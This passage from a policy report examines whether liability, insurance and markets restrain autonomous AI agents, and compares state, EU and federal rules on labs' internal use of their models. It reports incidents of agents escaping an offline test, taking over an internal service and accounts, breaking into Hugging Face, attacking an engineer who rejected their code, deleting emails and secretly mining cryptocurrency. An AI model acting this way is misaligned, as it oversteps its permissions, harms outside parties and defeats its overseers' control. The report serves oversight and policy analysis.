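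Liability, insurance and customers also affect how dangerous the first unreviewed runs are. When a deployer first drops review, the expected harm per run is *s*/*k*. If dropping review saves the lab and the business $100 per run each, that harm is $1,000 at the lab and $125 at the business. If it saves the business $800 per run, the business also drops review at an expected harm of $1,000.

Evidence from real companies is mixed. The software company that told its engineers to double their output had the ordinary reasons to protect its product, but its staff still reviewed a smaller share of code changes. AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. In July 2025 an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. Grok's developer took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Grok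 was answering questions rather than acting as an agent, but the case shows that a company can embarrass itself badly without losing most of its users.

Markets only partly restrained even the self-driving cars that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, while the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber could be sued, had a famous brand to protect and employed a person to supervise the car, but it faced market penalties only after the death. A regulator, rather than customers or insurers, took away the licence of Cruise, another self-driving car company.

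Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain when this kind of punishment fails. After a car crash, people can usually tell which company's product was at fault, so its reputation suffers at once. Social media companies have faced less pressure because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Break-ins by AI agents have so far been closer to social media harms, since Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it.

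An older post on the blog Cold Takes predicted that developers would need some level of safety to sell AI at all and would react to early problems, but that this would not be enough, because safety is hard to measure and the incentive to race ahead is strong. If so, market pressure mostly removes the failures that customers can see. Customers might not notice an agent that finishes its task but breaks into another company's server on the way.

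The argument also depends on the settings being more separate than they are. The GTG-1002 hackers and the Pentagon both used Anthropic's models, and a model that OpenAI sells was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. When a provider loosens a product's default permissions, criminals can benefit as well as programmers. When it bans an account or adds a monitor to protect its reputation, market pressure affects criminals who would otherwise ignore it. Dangerous autonomy is therefore less likely to appear in one setting long before the others, because a new capability can reach a lab's customers, including criminals, within weeks.

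Weak market pressure may not be the main cause of such accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems with many complex and tightly connected parts will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresees. On that view, a bank with thousands of connected agents could have a similar accident despite its lawyers and insurers. Weak market pressure could still contribute, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to keep its agents apart and watch them closely.

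### What the public record leaves out

Most of the detailed evidence about unreviewed agents comes from labs, partly because labs publish it. Platformer notes that nobody required OpenAI to release so much detail about the July attack, and that the company voluntarily let outside researchers investigate. A lab may benefit from such publicity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the incident "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He thinks OpenAI advertises the danger of its technology to make it seem powerful and worth investing in. That may explain the tone of OpenAI's first announcement, but the later reports exposed ignored warnings and gave California material for a lawsuit.

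Armed forces usually classify their failures, and criminals hide theirs. Suppose labs have 20 serious incidents in a year and half become public, while armed forces have 100 and 2% become public. The public record would show ten incidents at labs and two in armed forces, even though armed forces had five times as many. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the record can show that dangerous autonomy has appeared in labs but not that it appeared there first.

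Labs' disclosures are also incomplete, sometimes because the labs do not know what happened. In September 2026 an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send strange files to Hugging Face's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that outside experts agreed the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents, though they found no evidence of a breach at that time. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than its August report described. Outsiders have linked the agents to other incidents, including one at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these only after others had made them public.

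Ordinary businesses have their own reasons to keep failures quiet. A company whose agent harms a customer may refund the money or settle confidentially. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss these cases. The customer-facing failures that became public, such as Air Canada's wrong advice and Replit's deleted database, mostly hurt a customer who could complain. They were also much less serious than a break-in at another company, as we would expect if the claim were true, but selective reporting could produce the same pattern.

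Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes three failures from early 2026 outside the usual laboratory tests. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, and a Chinese agent secretly used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He writes that "three in three weeks is a pattern." Individuals seem to have run the first two agents with little supervision, and the third was still in training at its developer. None was a company's agent serving paying customers, which fits the claim. But Krueger, who founded a group that campaigns on AI risk, chose these cases because they were striking, and three examples are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

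Researchers can't properly compare the settings without knowing how many times agents ran in each one, and no public source seems to count this. California alleges more than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's testing, but calculating a rate also requires the number of test runs. Eighty incidents in 100,000 runs would be far more worrying than 80 in ten billion. Anthropic has published the number of agents working at one time on an internal platform and the number of customers' tool calls in a sample, but these figures measure different things and neither is a number of runs.

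A setting with a high rate of serious incidents also will not necessarily have the first one. Suppose that agents inside labs complete 10 million runs a year and cause eight serious incidents per million runs, while customers' agents complete 1 billion runs and cause half an incident per million. Labs would then expect 80 incidents a year and customers 500. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a customer's agent causes the first one is 500/580, or 86%, although each customer run is 16 times safer. Ordinary commerce could therefore produce the first serious incident because it runs agents far more often, even if liability, insurance and customers restrain those agents as intended.

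More incidents would help show whether dangerous autonomy appears first in these settings, but there may not be more small ones before a large one. An outside investigator of the July attack calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

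## What can restrain autonomy where markets do not?

Governments can regulate a lab's agents without waiting for someone to sue the lab, refuse to insure it or cancel a contract. Their rules have to cover models that the lab uses but has not released, but most AI rules apply only once a company puts a product on the market.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU AI Act, laws in California and New York, and a US Senate bill as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Second, internal systems change all the time, but companies assess them only at fixed moments or when they themselves judge that enough has changed. Third, regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist.

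### What the states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on internal use. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a lab can't avoid the law by never releasing one.

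Neither law defines "extensively". The term surely covers Anthropic's platform, where about 30,000 agents work at once. It may not cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because a lab could argue that it was evaluating the model rather than using it.

Quarterly summaries are also slow. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. The company decides for itself which changes are important enough to disclose, and may judge each one too small even if together they make the model much more capable. The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, or two reporting periods. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three days after they got back onto the internet.

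Companies have to report serious incidents faster, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so California would have required OpenAI to report it only on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

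The states must also take most of what they receive on trust. Kwon and Casper point out that companies send summaries instead of the underlying test results, and that neither law gives regulators a way to verify them. New York makes large developers register, so the state knows whom to ask but not which models they run. California protects employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

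Kwon and Casper finished too early to analyse Illinois's frontier-model bill, SB 315, which had passed by the time Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft released in June. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote a federal bill that would override parts of all three state laws, which her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls "closely related". If Illinois used the same wording on internal use as the other two states, its law has the same gaps.

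### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, though it calls the question open. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which by the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act may also apply if a lab's staff in Paris use an agent that runs in California, or use only the agent's output.

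This argument is weaker for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, because the relevant article mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. An agent with tools and permissions is such a system. But recitals guide the interpretation of EU law without creating duties, so a court could reject this reading.

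A lab might also claim an exemption. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo thinks this covers models built to study how AI works, but not an agent that helps develop the next product. The European Commission could interpret "scientific" more broadly. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, which might include a hacking test of an unreleased model.

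Kwon and Casper interpret the Act in much the same way, but they cite Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* with several Apollo researchers, so their agreement adds little independent support. They also find that regulators would learn less about a purely internal model than about a released one. The code of practice for these models requires detailed reports when a company markets a model, but for an internal one, regulators would mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, and a report if something serious went wrong.

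### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would regulate internal use much more strictly than the state laws. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess the risks of internal use as well as release. The assessors would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. They would have seven days to report that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier finding, and 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the commerce secretary.

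The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day per violation, roughly a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in early 2026, but wilful disobedience would also be a crime.

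The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. A developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken control of one of its internal services. If that counted, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have disagreed that it counted.

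The standard that assessors would apply lets a developer pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if the developer skips precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion. It passes, even if $1 million spent on monitoring would halve that risk. The test compares only total benefit with total risk, whereas the formula from the first section compares the cost of each check with the harm it prevents. The bill also directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements, which could close this gap.

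*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that the same two representatives released in June, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave states their power over what happens at or after deployment (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). If deployment means giving a model to outsiders, as it does in SB 53, states would lose much of their power over internal use, where market pressure is weak. But Rep. Trahan's office says that the draft's safety plans would cover "internal and external deployment decisions", which suggests that some internal use would count as deployment.

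Supporters of such a clause want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Anthropic has also privately given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to meet the threshold in California's law, which is more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to be caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department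 would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures, the commerce secretary could issue the order directly.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in this because the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

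Under either bill, officials could act before anyone died, but they would have to show that a disaster was close. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion in damage. To stop OpenAI's agents during the attack, the government would have had to argue within days that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

A smaller House bill would let federal evaluators ask labs to estimate how much AI development work happens without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Labs could decline to take part, but those that did would provide a figure missing from both Anthropic's index and OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time.

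| Law or proposal | Rules for internal use | Who could stop internal use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety plan, quarterly summaries | Nobody, under this law | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, plus registration | Nobody, under this law | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly summaries, outside assessment | Commerce secretary | Not passed, under revision |
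| Great American AI Act | Safety plan covering internal deployment | Unclear | Discussion draft, since split into several bills |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation of the lab and its models | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, under revision |

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith reported on 2 December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

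Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new version would also leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump could veto it, and the Democrats' majorities of at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

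### Making labs pay for disasters they could not afford

A legislature could instead try to restore the financial incentive to be careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed one way in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Labs could neither pay for nor insure a large enough disaster, so Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that risk when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the lab can pay for. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The award would be largest when the precautions needed to prevent the smaller harm would also have made a disaster much less likely.

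In the earlier invented example, one escape in 1,000 led to a disaster, and the lab's limited assets left outsiders to bear about $80 million of expected harm per escape. In each smaller case, Weil's awards would add about that much to the $1 million in compensation. If only one victim in ten sued and won, each award would have to be ten times as large. Awards that large would also give more victims a reason to sue, which Hugging Face declined to do.

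The main objection is that nobody knows the odds, since courts have no data on a disaster that has never happened. If one escape in 100,000 leads to disaster, the right addition is $0.8 million instead of $80 million. But a court that awards nothing because it can't estimate the risk is in effect treating the risk as zero, which is probably a worse estimate.

The US Constitution may be a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and the award in this example is 80 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, but Weil's awards would concern a risk to almost everyone outside it. A statute could authorise these awards but would have to respect the same limits.

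A legislature could also require labs to buy insurance and share the cost of a disaster, as Congress did with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added government money and capped the industry's liability. Under the current version, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion, which is the most the industry has to pay. No accident has yet required these contributions.

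Critics mainly object to the cap. Suppose six labs, each with $20 billion in assets, agree to pay up to $5 billion each after a disaster, and one of them causes $100 billion of harm.

| Arrangement | The lab at fault pays | The other five pay | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $20 billion | Nothing | $20 billion |
| Pool with a cap | $5 billion | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Pool, with no cap for the lab at fault | $20 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |

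With the cap, victims receive more, but the careless lab's share of the harm, *k*, falls from 20% to 5%. If the cap doesn't apply to the lab at fault, victims receive even more and the careless lab pays as much as before. Congress capped nuclear liability because companies would not build reactors without the cap, but labs are already building frontier models.

A pool also gives each member a reason to watch the others, since each would have to help pay for the others' accidents. The nuclear industry has had its own inspection body since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. AI labs might find inspecting each other harder, because a rival's inspectors could learn how a lab's models work. Compulsory insurance has a similar difficulty, since Shavell found that it tends to improve care only when insurers can see how careful a company is.

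### Outside evaluators, safety cases and the White House accord

Labs could give insurers and the public more information by letting in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside labs and committed Anthropic to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

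Evaluators inside a lab can notice things that a quarterly summary leaves out. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board, six weeks before the attack. Some OpenAI staff already knew about it, however, and that did not prevent the attack. An embedded evaluator helps only if they can take the warning to someone who will act on it. Kwon and Casper point out that US regulators have inspectors at nuclear plants, with live access to monitoring data. An evaluator invited by a lab can complain, publish what their agreement allows, or leave, but they can't order the lab to stop.

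A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a lab could make, for example that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the lab's controls would prevent one. Before a training run, the lab has no finished model to test, so it would have to predict the model's abilities from earlier models or rely on its controls.

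In a safety case for the ExploitGym test, OpenAI might have written that its agents could do no harm because they were offline. That would have been wrong, but a reviewer could have asked how OpenAI knew, and why it had no monitor on the test. A safety case constrains a developer or operator only if someone can reject it. British operators of offshore oil platforms can't start work until a regulator accepts theirs. A lab that approves its own safety case can approve a weak one when it is in a hurry.

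The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less than this. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A company that breaks a public promise may face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled people about safety. A specific promise is therefore riskier to break than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Legislation can strengthen such promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and the FRONTIER Act would allow the government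 to issue an order in response to an outside assessor's warning.

### Armed forces, criminals and cheap tasks

Most of these measures apply to the companies that train frontier models, so they affect other users of AI only through those companies.

| Measure | Armed forces | Criminals | Cheap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on frontier developers | Through the supplier, with exemptions | Through the supplier's safeguards and security | Hardly at all |
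| Weil's punitive damages | Possibly against a contractor | Possibly against the model's developer | When a small accident points to a larger danger |
| Compulsory insurance and a pool | Through the supplier, if policies cover military use | Could compensate victims | Not worth the cost for most tasks |
| Evaluators, safety cases and the accord | Only before the supplier delivers the model | Could find weak safeguards | Could improve default settings |

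The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An assessor could examine whether an AI model might escape from the lab, but would not have to consider what the Pentagon might lawfully do with it. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments. The main restraints on US forces are still the military's own rules and direct requirements from Congress.

Criminals will not write safety cases or buy insurance, and even large damages awards do not deter people a court can't find. But regulators can require a developer to guard its model's weights against theft and test whether its safeguards stop hackers, and the developer can ban accounts. For an open-weight model, such rules have to work before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights among the changes that could require a new risk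 assessment. The Act would be hard to enforce against a developer in China, and it does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of which are good enough for attacks that rely on stolen passwords.

Cheap tasks mostly need no new law, because a mistake that costs $2 to undo does not justify a $100 check. Saxena reports that companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no ordinary coding job comes near a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The dangerous tasks are those that only look reversible, such as an agent's test that can reach a live database. Under Weil's proposal, the developer might owe damages if an accident exposed a flaw that could do far more harm elsewhere. For everyone else, backups, narrow permissions and safer default settings would probably prevent more damage than any of these laws.
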